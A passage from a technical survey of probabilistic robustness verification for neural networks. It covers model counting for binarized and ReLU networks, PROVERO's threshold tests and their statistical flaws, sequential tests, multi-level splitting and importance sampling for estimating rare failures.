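The paper also tested two forms of adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the ordinary training data. Of 16 networks trained this way, 11 had more failing inputs than the corresponding plain network, six under one defence and five under the other. Baluta and colleagues take this as confirmation of an earlier suggestion that plain binarized networks are more robust than adversarially trained ones, but the guarantee on their estimates is too weak to confirm it. Each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8, so the ratio of two estimates must exceed 3.24 to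 show which true count is larger. The largest ratio among the 16 was 1.86. Only 5,051 images lie within two flips of an original, so running the network on all of them would have given exact counts.

Simpler methods would have sufficed for much of the robustness study. The largest perturbation set had about 75 million images, few enough for a graphics processor to test one by one. When about 10% of inputs fail, fewer than 200 random samples are enough to estimate the number of failures within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence, the same guarantee that hashing gives. Hashing is worth the extra computation when the input space is too large to enumerate and failures are too rare to estimate by random sampling.

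Another experiment shows that a count depends heavily on which inputs are included. A trojan attack trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. One such attack succeeded on 77.7% of test images with the trigger, but on only 0.19% of *all* possible images with the trigger. Nearly all of those look like random dots, so the second figure is a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed on the digits the network receives in use.

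### Exact counts and checked counts

Binary decision diagrams also make exact counting possible for binarized networks. A decision diagram is a graph in which each node tests one binary variable and has a branch for each value. Every path ends at a leaf marked 0 or 1. Merging identical parts keeps the graph small, and a single pass from the leaves upwards then counts the assignments that lead to 1, including both values of any variable a path skips. Constraints of the form "at least k of n variables are true" have small diagrams, because the nodes only need to distinguish how many variables so far are true, which takes roughly k(n − k) nodes.

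*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds such diagrams for each block of a network and combines them. On 120 robustness problems, the tool finished every count, while NPAQ timed out on five. Its average speedup over NPAQ ranged from 5 to 1,340 times across the settings tested. On one network with 784 inputs, it took about four minutes per image to cover all of the roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ possible changes of up to six pixels.

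The weakness is the amount of memory the diagrams need. For a network with 36 inputs and no restriction on the perturbation, the tool took three hours and used diagrams with 153 million nodes. With 64 inputs, it failed to finish within eight hours.

Exact counts also made it possible to check NPAQ's estimates, which are meant to fall within a factor of 1.8 of the true count 80% of the time. Of 115 estimates, 89 (77%) did. The shortfall is small enough to be chance, but users should take the 20% error allowance seriously.

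Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, improved the hashing approach by using a SAT solver that handles "at least k" constraints directly, without the sorting circuits. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, their counter finished 868 of the 960 robustness formulas in NPAQ's benchmark, while ApproxMC, the general-purpose counter behind NPAQ, finished 770. Counting failing inputs was harder than deciding whether one existed, which the new solver did for all 960 formulas in at most 75 seconds each.

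The counter can also produce a certificate, which records the parity constraints and the solutions found. A separate, formally verified program then checks that the solver missed no solutions. Yang and colleagues obtained fully checked counts for 86% of the formulas, compared with 4% for earlier tools. They also found a bug in their own solver in the process. The certificate rules out software errors but not an unlucky draw of constraints, so the confidence is still 80%.

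In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues extend counting from binarized networks to quantized networks, which store numbers with only a few bits.

### Counting for ReLU networks

Most networks are not binarized, and binarizing one changes which inputs fail. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the counting problem for general networks. It also defines the violation rate, the count divided by the total number of allowed inputs, which equals p under the uniform distribution.

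The count is finite only if the inputs are discrete, so they are rounded to a fixed number of decimals. In the running example f(x) = 1.8 − ReLU(x1 + x2), a grid with step 0.1 has 441 points in the square, of which 3 fail, a rate of 0.0068. With step 0.01, the rate is 210/40,401, or 0.0052, close to the continuous value of 0.005.

Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete by checking that the NP-completeness proof of Katz and colleagues preserves the number of solutions. That proof represents a clause by 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its terms. This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The one-to-one match between solutions requires every input to be 0 or 1, because two terms of 0.5 would also give s = 1 and satisfy the clause.

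Their exact counter uses an ordinary deterministic verifier to check whether any input in a region fails and whether any passes. If none fails, the region adds nothing to the count, and if none passes, the whole region counts. Otherwise the counter cuts the region in half and repeats. In the running example, six cuts leave only the corner square [0.75, 1]², which has 1/64 of the area. The counter must then follow the diagonal line x1 + x2 = 1.8 down to the resolution of the grid, which takes most of the time. In higher dimensions, the number of small boxes along such a boundary grows very quickly. The counter needed more than three hours for small networks with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five. The branch-and-bound algorithm PV, by Boetius and colleagues, also solves this counting problem.

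### CountingProVe

For larger cases, Marzari and colleagues propose a randomized method called CountingProVe, which computes a lower bound on p as follows.

1. Sample failing inputs in the current region and cut the region at their median along one coordinate, so that about half the failures lie on each side.
2. Keep one side, chosen by a coin flip, and discard the other. Repeat until s cuts have made the region small enough for the exact counter.
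3. Count the failures in what remains, express them as a share of the *original* region, and multiply by 2^s to make up for the discarded halves. Then multiply by 2^(−β), where β is a small safety margin.
4. Run the whole procedure t times and report the smallest result.

The proof uses the fact that each failing input survives s coin flips with probability 2^(−s), wherever the cuts fall. Multiplying the surviving share by 2^s therefore gives p on average, and the safety margin lowers this average to 2^(−β)p. Because the result is nonnegative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds p with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest of t independent results exceeds p only if all of them do, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). The paper uses β = 0.02 and t = 350, so this bound is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

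The cuts affect only how tight the bound is. In the running example, the median of the failing inputs along x1 is about 0.941. A cut there puts failures covering 0.0025 of the square on each side, and doubling either amount gives exactly p = 0.005. A cut at x1 = 0 leaves all the failures on the right, so a run returns either 0.01 or 0 before the safety margin is applied. The average is still correct, but the smallest of 350 runs will almost certainly be 0.

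To get an upper bound, CountingProVe applies the same procedure to the inputs that pass and subtracts the result from 1. Marzari and colleagues report 99% confidence in the resulting interval, but the proof establishes this only for each bound separately. The confidence that both bounds hold is at least 98.4%.

The method was tested on 34 ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using a property about a distant and much slower intruder. Its intervals for the share of failing inputs were on average 2.83 percentage points wide and took about four hours per network, while the exact counter timed out after 24 hours on every network. For one network the interval was 2.35% to 5.22%, which is more informative than a single counterexample.

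Plain sampling, however, would have taken much less computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,000 random inputs give an interval of the same width at the same confidence, while CountingProVe uses millions of samples just to place its cuts. The safety margin also limits how tight the upper bound can be. Even with perfect cuts, multiplying the passing share by 2^(−0.02) lowers it by about 1.4 percentage points, so the interval for the running example would be roughly 0.49% to 1.87%. At these settings the method could not show that p is below 1%.

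On one of the 34 networks, CountingProVe returned an interval of 0 to 2.54% for the violation rate. α,β-CROWN, the deterministic verifier, proved in 74 seconds that this network has no violations. ε-ProVe, a later method from the group that developed CountingProVe, uses samples to identify regions that are probably safe.

### Networks with one input

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that counting is also #P-hard for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The argument is that a recurrent network run for a single step is an ordinary network. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting remains #P-complete for ReLU networks with a single input and only three neurons per layer, if the number of layers can grow.

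The construction encodes an assignment of truth values as one number. Written in base 4, the number has a digit 1 for each true variable and 3 for each false one, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The network processes the digits one at a time and outputs the number of unsatisfied clauses, so it outputs 0 on exactly those of the 2^n encoded inputs that represent solutions of the formula. Limiting the number of inputs or the width is therefore not enough to make counting easy. The proof covers only the encoded inputs, and whether it extends to all real numbers between 0 and 1 is an open question.

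*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists the counting versions of several other properties as open problems, including fairness between groups and information leakage. According to the paper, the simpler ones are probably #P-complete for ReLU networks. For networks with sigmoid activations, the right complexity class may not have been defined yet.

Bournez and colleagues also consider the yes-or-no question of whether more than half of the encoded inputs give zero. This problem is complete for PP, the class of problems of deciding whether a majority of possible solutions are valid, and is at least as hard as any problem in NP. If a zero counts as a failure, the question is whether p exceeds a threshold θ of ½. Sampling cannot answer this question in general, because p may exceed ½ by a single input in 2^n. With a tolerance band above θ, the number of samples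 needed no longer depends on the network.

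## Testing by random sampling whether failures are below a threshold

The simplest threshold test draws N perturbations at random, runs the network on each, and accepts only if none of them fails. It needs no access to the weights, and neither the size of the network nor the number of input dimensions affects N. If the draws are independent, a network with failure probability p passes with probability (1 − p)^N. For any p of θ or more this is at most (1 − θ)^N, so the analyst picks N large enough to bring that number down to δ:

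N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − θ), or roughly ln(1/δ)/θ when θ is small.

With θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this gives N = 4,603. A run of 4,603 samples without a failure shows with 99% confidence that p is below 0.001. The network in the running example has p = 0.005 and would pass about once in ten billion attempts.

This test also rejects many good networks. A network with p = 0.0005, half the permitted rate, passes only 10% of the time, and one with p = 0.0001 passes 63% of the time. To accept such networks reliably, the analyst has to allow a few failures in the sample and needs to know how many.

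### Confidence intervals for the failure probability

The Clopper–Pearson interval answers this exactly. Suppose k of the N samples fail. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ/2, and the lower limit is the value at which k or more would. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, write the two limits as quantiles of the beta distribution,

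lower = B(δ/2; k, N − k + 1), upper = B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, N − k),

where B(q; a, b) is the number that a Beta(a, b) variable stays below with probability q. The lower limit is 0 when nothing fails. An analyst who cares only about the upper limit can spend the whole of δ on it, and with k = 0 this gives back the 4,603 samples above. One failure is acceptable with 6,636 samples and two with 8,403. A network with p = 0.0001 passes the last of these tests 95% of the time.

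Hoeffding's inequality, which the previous section used, is easier to calculate with but gives much wider intervals when failures are rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 samples from the running example fail. The 99% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.0034 to 0.0071, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.005 ± 0.016, which includes zero. Hoeffding's interval is the same width for every p, so it has to be wide enough for p = ½, where the outcomes vary most. At p = 0.005 their variance is only a fiftieth as large. Clopper–Pearson needs fewer samples even in the worst case. For an estimate within ±0.01 at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues report that Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 samples and Clopper–Pearson at most 9,701.

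The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is unsafe here because its width is proportional to the square root of k(N − k). When no samples fail (k = 0), the interval shrinks to the single point zero, however small the number of samples N.

Chernoff bounds sit between the two. They are closed formulas like Hoeffding's, but they take account of p. If p̂ is the observed share of failures, the versions relevant here are

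P(p̂ ≥ p + a) ≤ exp(−Na²/(3p)) and P(p̂ ≤ p − a) ≤ exp(−Na²/(2p)).

The corresponding exponent in Hoeffding's inequality is −2Na². At p = 0.001, the first Chernoff exponent is about 167 times as large, so the same guarantee needs about 1/167 as many samples.

### How PROVERO works

Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO in 2020 to answer the threshold question with a tolerance band. With probability at least 1 − δ, it should answer "yes" if p ≤ θ and "no" if p > θ + η. The direct approach is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the estimate with θ + η/2. The paper's version of this baseline takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples regardless of p, which is 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. A much smaller sample is enough when p is far from θ, such as when p is 0.3 and θ is 0.1.

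PROVERO's building block is a tester that takes two numbers θ1 < θ2 and uses one set of samples to distinguish p ≤ θ1 from p > θ2. It picks a cut-off t between them and answers "low" if p̂ ≤ t and "high" otherwise. (The paper calls these answers "yes" and "no", like the final verdicts.) The Chernoff bounds set the number of samples. To avoid a wrong "high" when p = θ1, the tester needs 3θ1 ln(1/δ)/(t − θ1)² samples, and to avoid a wrong "low" when p = θ2 it needs 2θ2 ln(1/δ)/(θ2 − t)². Raising t lowers the first requirement and raises the second, so the cheapest cut-off makes them equal:

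N = (√(3θ1) + √(2θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² × ln(1/δ).

If p lies between θ1 and θ2, the tester may give either answer. The squared gap between θ1 and θ2 is in the denominator of the sample-size formula, so wide intervals need fewer samples. PROVERO therefore starts with the widest intervals available and narrows them only if it has to.

1. Compute n = 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η), counting a negative logarithm as zero. This is the largest number of tests that can occur, and each test gets an error allowance of δ/n.
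2. Run the tester on a *proving interval*, which starts as (0, θ). If the answer is "low", stop and return "yes".
3. Run the tester on a *refuting interval*, which starts as (θ + η, 1). If the answer is "high", stop and return "no".
4. Halve both intervals, keeping the ends at θ and θ + η fixed, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Skip an interval once its width is down to η.
5. When both are that narrow, run the tester on (θ, θ + η) and return its verdict.

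A "low" on a proving interval is strong evidence that p is below the interval's upper end, θ. A "high" on a refuting interval is strong evidence that p is above the interval's lower end, θ + η. After the opposite answer in either case, the algorithm moves on to the next test. Baluta and colleagues limit the total error with a union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of the n tests has an error probability of at most δ/n, the total is at most δ, even though the outcome of one test determines whether the next one takes place. Using δ/n instead of δ increases the sample size only modestly, because the sample size depends only logarithmically on the error probability.

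For example, if θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, then n is about 19.5. The table gives the algorithm's first four tests and the expected number of failures in each if p = 0.3.

| Interval | Samples | Ends the run if | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving, (0, 0.1) | 152 | none fail | 46 |
| Refuting, (0.101, 1) | 37 | 14 or more fail | 11 |
| Proving, (0.05, 0.1) | 2,110 | 154 or fewer fail | 633 |
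| Refuting, (0.101, 0.5505) | 96 | 25 or more fail | 29 |

About one run in five ends with a "no" at the 37-sample test. Most of the others end at the 96-sample test, after 2,395 samples in total. Baluta and colleagues give a figure of 4,246 samples for this case without showing how they calculated it, but both totals are far below 55 million.

### What the evaluation found

Baluta and colleagues presented PROVERO at the software engineering conference ICSE in May 2021. Their evaluation focuses on scale and running time, though it also reports a correlation with the strength of known attacks and a test of the randomized classifier PixelDP. It covers 38 networks: 33 MNIST digit classifiers with up to about 90,000 hidden units, and five well-known ImageNet photograph classifiers with 15 to 50 million. Pairing the images with several perturbation radii produced 36,971 test cases. PROVERO answered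 "yes" or "no" in more than 95% of the MNIST cases, with a limit of 600 seconds each, and in more than 98% of the ImageNet cases, with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The rest came back as "none", which is odd because the tester's two cut-offs coincide by construction, so the algorithm as printed always answers "yes" or "no".

The ImageNet perturbations were very small. They came from L2 balls with a radius of at most 14/255, spread over about 150,000 colour values for VGG16. If those values run from 0 to 1, a typical random perturbation changes each one by about 1/28 of a step on the 255-step scale. It would be unusual for a network to change its answer after so small a perturbation, so a "yes" in these cases is only weak evidence that the network is robust.

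The paper also compares PROVERO with ERAN's zonotope analysis, describing ERAN as the most scalable deterministic verifier of the time. On the MNIST networks, at perturbation sizes above 0.05, ERAN reached no conclusion for more than half the inputs, while PROVERO finished every case. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. Wherever ERAN proved robustness, PROVERO also returned "yes", which is correct because p is then zero.

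PROVERO checks only whether failures are rare, while ERAN checks whether there are any, so these results do not make PROVERO the better verifier. In the running example, with θ and η both at 0.01, PROVERO should return "yes" and a deterministic verifier should return "fails". ERAN's results also date from around 2020. By 2025, α,β-CROWN could resolve some verification queries on VGG-16, one of the networks on which ERAN had timed out.

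### How much the guarantee says and how much it costs

In the MNIST comparison with ERAN, the threshold θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001. A "yes" at these settings rules out only values of p above θ + η = 0.0011, eleven times the threshold.

These settings also disable half of the algorithm. PROVERO tests a proving interval only if it is wider than η, and the widest one has width θ. In the settings that Baluta and colleagues report for the scalability tests, θ is never larger than η, so PROVERO tested no proving intervals. It could still return "no" early, but it could return "yes" only after testing all the refuting intervals and running the final test. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, this takes 83,121 samples, which is the median that the paper reports.

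Baluta and colleagues report savings over the baseline of 27 times (θ = η = 0.01) and 687 times (θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001) on the MNIST networks, and 74 times on the ImageNet networks. The ImageNet figure probably understates the saving. At θ = η = 0.001, the algorithm as printed can use at most about 177,500 samples in a run, but the paper reports an average of 657,885 for VGG16, which is consistent with a total over the four radii tried on each image.

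The baseline, however, is an easy one to beat. Its factor of 12 comes from a Chernoff bound with p set to 1, its largest possible value. To separate θ from θ + η with a cut-off halfway between them, the analyst needs only one side of Hoeffding's inequality for each kind of error, with a margin of η/2. This takes

N = 2 ln(1/δ)/η²

samples, or 9.2 million instead of 55 million. Against that baseline, the savings on the MNIST networks shrink to about 4.5 and 115 times.

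Most of what remains comes from the Chernoff bound's use of a small θ, and very little from the sequence of intervals. The table compares ways to separate p ≤ 0.0001 from p > 0.0011 with errors of at most 1%.

| Method | Samples |
|---|---|
| PROVERO's estimation baseline | 55.3 million |
| One-sided Hoeffding | 9.2 million |
| PROVERO, run ending in "yes" at the final test | 83,121 |
| PROVERO's tester, called once on (θ, θ + η) | 18,996 |
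| Exact binomial test | 11,000 |

The exact binomial test is the simplest of the five. It draws 11,000 samples and returns "yes" if at most four of them fail. When p = 0.0001, the expected number of failures is 1.1, and the probability of a wrong "no" is 0.5%. When p = 0.0011, the expected number is 12.1, and the probability of a wrong "yes" is 0.7%. A larger p makes a wrong "yes" even less likely. For this pair of hypotheses, the test uses less than a seventh as many samples as PROVERO's median run. PROVERO is more efficient when p is far above the threshold, because it can then return "no" after a few dozen samples.

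An analyst with 83,121 samples could also drop the tolerance. If none of the samples fails, then p is below 0.000055 with 99% confidence, which is 20 times lower than the bound of 0.0011.

### An error in the upper-tail bound

The proof of PROVERO's guarantee has a gap. Baluta and colleagues state both Chernoff bounds for every deviation a between 0 and 1. The lower-tail bound is valid, but the upper-tail bound is a standard result only when a is at most p, and for larger a it can be far too small. With p = 0.001, a = 0.5 and a single sample, the bound on the probability that p̂ reaches 0.501 is exp(−83), or less than 10⁻³⁶. The true probability is 0.001, because p̂ is 1 whenever the sample fails.

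PROVERO's first refuting tests are such a case, with few samples and large deviations. At θ = η = 0.001, one of the settings used for ImageNet, the first refuting interval is (0.002, 1). The formula gives 17 samples and a cut-off of 0.054, so a single failure among the 17 produces a "no". A network with p = 0.001 meets the threshold and should get a "yes" in at least 99% of runs, but this test alone gives it a wrong "no" in 1.7% of runs.

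The flaw in the proof does not affect PROVERO's positive certificates, because a wrong "yes" requires too few failures in the sample and so depends only on the lower-tail bound. The published settings with other values of θ and η also seem unaffected, because the bound has enough slack elsewhere. Replacing the Chernoff bounds with exact binomial probabilities would repair the proof and require fewer samples.

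### Errors across many certificates

The error probability δ applies to each run, so with δ = 0.01 the guarantee allows an average of about 370 wrong verdicts over the 36,971 test cases. The real number was probably much lower, since a test is rarely wrong when p is far from the threshold, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

A 1% error rate per image is tolerable for a claim such as "about 90% of these images have a low failure probability", but not for a claim that every certificate in a list is correct. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each of m tests at an error of δ/m so that, by the union bound, the total error is at most δ. Over all 36,971 cases, this means an error of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per test. The failure-free test for p < 0.001 then needs 15,116 samples, 3.3 times the 4,603 needed without the correction. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni.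 It tests the result with the strongest evidence at δ/m, the next at δ/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first result that is not significant at its level.

The same arithmetic applies when several tests produce a single number, as when an analyst tests one radius after another to find the largest at which a network still passes. Each test can err. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, examined searches with a maximum of 22 to 32 tests at δ = 0.01 and point out that confidence in the result is only 68% to 78%. Dividing δ among the tests restored 99% confidence, took about 1.5 times as many samples and changed the radius by less than 1%. Baluta and colleagues report 99% confidence for radii found by such a search, which is correct for each test but not for the search as a whole.

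Selection causes the same problem but is harder to notice. If an analyst compares 100 versions of a network on one set of samples and certifies the one with the fewest failures, that version may have done well on those samples by chance. Testing it on a fresh set removes the bias. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of reduced circuits in models of nervous systems, computes its Clopper–Pearson bounds on samples not used in the search, then applies Holm's method across all the circuits it reports.

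The choice of threshold needs similar care. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) certifies that an update to a model changes its behaviour only where the developer said it would. The advance records of its experiment did not include the tolerance, and the test ran at a sixteenth of the nominal error level to account for four candidates and four tolerances. A Clopper–Pearson limit avoids the correction for multiple tolerances because it bounds p itself, so an analyst can compare it with any number of thresholds afterwards.

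### Rerunning a test and stopping early

Rerunning a test until the network passes voids the guarantee. If a network whose failure rate is above the threshold has a 1% chance of passing each run, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 runs, and it is certain to pass eventually if the reruns continue. The certificate from the passing run looks the same as a legitimate one, so a reader can't detect the problem without knowing about the other runs.

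A milder version of this, which seems reasonable to the analyst, is to draw more samples after a failure. Suppose an analyst needs no failures in 4,603 samples to show that p is below 0.001, but gets one. One failure in 6,636 samples would also be enough, so the analyst draws 2,033 more. If one of those fails too, the analyst extends the sample to 8,403, where two failures are allowed. Each test is valid on its own, but for a network with p exactly 0.001, the chance of a false certificate rises from 1.0% to 1.6% with the first extension and to 2.0% with the second. With unlimited extensions it rises to 100%, because random fluctuations will eventually carry the upper limit below 0.001.

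Some published software uses unsound rules for deciding when to stop sampling. Budde and colleagues surveyed statistical model checkers, which estimate the probability of an event in a random system by simulating the system. Ten of the tools let the user set the desired precision and then stop automatically, but only two of these used a provably sound method. One of the unsound methods recomputes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval after every sample and stops once the interval is narrow enough.

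Stopping early is valid if the test accounts for repeated looks at the data. One way is to choose in advance when to look and divide δ among those looks. Another is to use an anytime-valid confidence sequence, which *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) defines as a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value. Because this guarantee covers every interval at once, the analyst can stop whenever the current one is good enough.

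*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains the construction in terms of gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that p is 0.001 or more. Each sample that passes multiplies the gambler's money by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If p = 0.001, the game is exactly fair, because 0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1, and for larger p the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, if p is 0.001 or more, the probability that the money *ever* reaches $100 is at most 1/100. So if it does reach $100, the analyst can stop sampling and certify p < 0.001 with 99% confidence.

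This game is a form of Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. If no failures occur, it takes 5,115 samples, about 11% more than the 4,603 of the fixed test, but each failure adds only about 2,560 samples instead of ending the attempt. A network with p = 0.0001 fails the fixed test 37% of the time, but always passes the sequential test eventually, after about 6,900 samples on average. For bad networks, the analyst also needs a way to give up, such as a cap on the number of samples or a second bet in the opposite direction.

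The bet above suits a network whose p is about 0.0001. An analyst who doesn't know p can split the money across bets for every possible value. *Where Did the Update Go?* shows that splitting it evenly adds a term of log(t + 1) after t samples, and attributes this term to the unknown rate rather than to the freedom to stop. Certifying p < 0.001 on a run without failures then takes about 14,200 samples, but the result is a full confidence sequence, so it covers all thresholds at once.

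Li and colleagues applied these ideas to PROVERO's problem. Their tool, ProCerDCL, replaces the family of intervals with a single sequential test. After each sample, it computes limits for p that remain valid despite the repeated checking. It returns "yes" once the upper limit is at most θ, "no" once the lower limit is above θ + η, and "none" if it reaches a preset cap first. Its guarantee is stricter than PROVERO's because "yes" means p ≤ θ with no tolerance added, and both "yes" and "no" count as errors when p lies between θ and θ + η.

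In radius searches on four image classifiers, with θ = 0.01 and η = 0.005, PROVERO used between 349,000 and 509,000 samples per search. ProCerDCL used between 83,000 and 143,000, or 3.6 to 4.2 times fewer. Part of this reduction comes from allowing ProCerDCL to return "none". When Li and colleagues restricted a version of their tool to "yes" or "no", as in PROVERO, it used only 2.3 to 2.5 times fewer samples than PROVERO. That version still used a family of intervals, which needs more samples than the single test. With the same kind of limits, the single test needed only about 75% to 81% as many.

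ProCerDCL is mainly meant to check whether compiling a network (translating it into faster code for particular hardware) changes its predictions. A failure is a perturbed input on which the original and compiled networks disagree. At θ = 0.001, ProCerDCL returned 817 "yes", 4 "no" and 19 "none" verdicts in 840 checks, with a median of 13,312 samples. It also tested a compiler with a known bug that had altered 52 of 10,000 predictions on unperturbed images. For each of 30 images, it sampled perturbations of the image and rejected the faulty version, after a median of about 1,000 samples, but accepted the repaired version.

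The gambler's test leaves little room for improvement. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives a lower bound on the average number of samples that any sequential test of a threshold needs. For a test with 1% errors in both directions, the bound is 4.5 divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true failure probability and the threshold. This divergence measures how much one sample reveals about which of the two values is right. If the true failure probability is 0.0001 and the threshold is 0.001, the bound is about 6,720 samples, and the gambler's test needs about 6,900. For PROVERO's own example, with a failure probability of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.101, the bound is only about 30 samples, compared with the 4,246 in the PROVERO paper.

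When the threshold θ is small, a better test doesn't reduce the number of samples much, because that number depends mainly on θ. Certifying that the failure probability p is below 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion samples, even if none of them fails.

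## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

Measuring a small failure probability takes even more samples than bounding it, because the sample has to contain enough failures to estimate their rate. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and when p = 10⁻⁹, plain sampling needs about 10¹¹ runs of the network to produce that many. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for 5 million runs of an image classifier with 2 million parameters. At that speed, 10¹¹ runs would take more than two years.

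Two older families of methods, multi-level splitting and importance sampling, reduce this cost by concentrating the runs near the failures.

### Multi-level splitting

Splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 to study particle transmission, writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. It needs a score that shows how close an input is to failing. For a classifier this can be s(x) = −f(x), the margin score with its sign reversed, which rises above zero when the input fails. For a ladder of levels L1 < L2 < … < LK = 0,

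p = P(s > L1) × P(s > L2 | s > L1) × … × P(s > 0 | s > L(K−1)).

Webb and colleagues use an adaptive version, which picks the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% reach, or at zero if more than 10% already fail. Multiply the running estimate by the share of inputs at or above the level.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and refill the population to N by copying survivors at random.
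4. Move each copy M times with a Markov chain. Each move proposes a small random change and rejects it if the score would drop below the level. A further acceptance rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the points distributed as the input distribution requires. With enough moves, the copies spread out as if they were fresh draws from above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

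In the running example, the first level keeps the tenth of the square where x1 + x2 is above about 1.106, and the second keeps the hundredth where the sum is above 1.717. Half of that region fails, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005.

Nine levels, each with probability 0.1, give a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. If the N points at each level are independent, each level's estimate has a relative error of 3/√N, and the nine errors combine to 9/√N. So 8,100 points per level give the same 10% error as 10¹¹ plain samples. Refills account for most of the network runs. With M = 1,000 moves per point, eight refills take about 65 million runs, roughly 1,500 times fewer than plain sampling.

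Webb and colleagues compared the method with plain sampling on networks of increasing size.

| Network | Plain samples | Time, plain sampling | Time, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision detector, 6 inputs | 10¹⁰ | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 × 10⁹ | 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, 2 million parameters | 5 × 10⁶ | 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

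Of the collision detector's 500 properties, 172 have counterexamples. Splitting found failures for all 172, while plain sampling missed the 8 rarest. Both methods returned zero for the other 328.

The perturbation sets for the image classifiers were L∞ balls of many radii. The two methods agreed closely at the larger radii, where plain sampling still finds failures. At smaller radii, the only check was whether the estimate stabilized as M grew. On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, with about four times as many input dimensions, needed longer chains.

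Another experiment tracked an MNIST network through certified training at radii up to 0.1, treating any failure probability below e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) as zero. Training lowered the failure probability at radius 0.2, but the probability at radius 0.3 began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. The trend is informative, but plain sampling could not confirm probabilities near the e⁻²⁵⁰ cutoff.

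### Confidence levels from two points

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) gives the finite-run error bound that Webb and colleagues' method lacks, but only under an idealised assumption. At each step, its algorithm removes only the lowest-scoring of its N points and replaces it with a moved copy of another. Each removal multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. The idealised assumption is that every replacement is an independent draw from the inputs that score above the point just removed. The number of removals before all N points fail then has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), where p is the failure probability. This distribution gives confidence intervals for p and a test of whether p is below a chosen threshold.

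For example, with two points and p = 10⁻¹⁰, the mean number of removals is 46. If a network still has a non-failing point after 64 removals, its p is below 10⁻¹⁰ with 99% confidence. At 50 moves per replacement, this takes about 3,200 runs of the network, while plain sampling would need 46 billion runs without a failure to establish the same bound.

Most of this saving depends on the idealised assumption. A replacement starts as a copy of an existing point and may still be close to that point after 50 moves. Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution approaches the ideal one as the number of moves grows, so the 99% figure holds only in the limit.

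Tit and colleagues' results on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks suggest that the gap matters. They ran the test on 225 problems with two points, 40 moves and θ = 10⁻⁵⁰. It certified all 107 cases that the exact verifier ERAN had proved, but also 9 of the 112 in which ERAN found the property to fail. These nine errors more likely occurred because the two points never reached the failing region than because θ was not low enough, which is Tit and colleagues' explanation. The networks have five inputs, so a region with less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the volume would be narrower in some direction than about 10⁻¹⁰ of the input range, finer than single-precision arithmetic can usually resolve. Ten repeat runs gave the same decisions, so repetition didn't expose the errors.

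The method scales well. On ImageNet photographs with θ = 10⁻¹⁵, it used only about 1,000 to 1,500 network runs per image, and certified 81% of images for the classifier ResNet50 at an L∞ radius of 0.02 and 59% at 0.06. It treated the network as a black box. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), by the same three researchers, makes the estimator more efficient by using the network's gradients, which take little computation.

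### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects for this by giving each failing input x the weight D(x)/q(x). Passing inputs get weight zero. The average weight then has expected value p, as long as q can produce every failing input.

In the running example under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/3, p is about 0.00007, and the most likely failing input is (0.9, 0.9). If q is the same noise centred on that point, half of the samples fail, and no failing sample has a weight above 0.0007. Reaching a 10% error then takes about 430 samples instead of 1.5 million.

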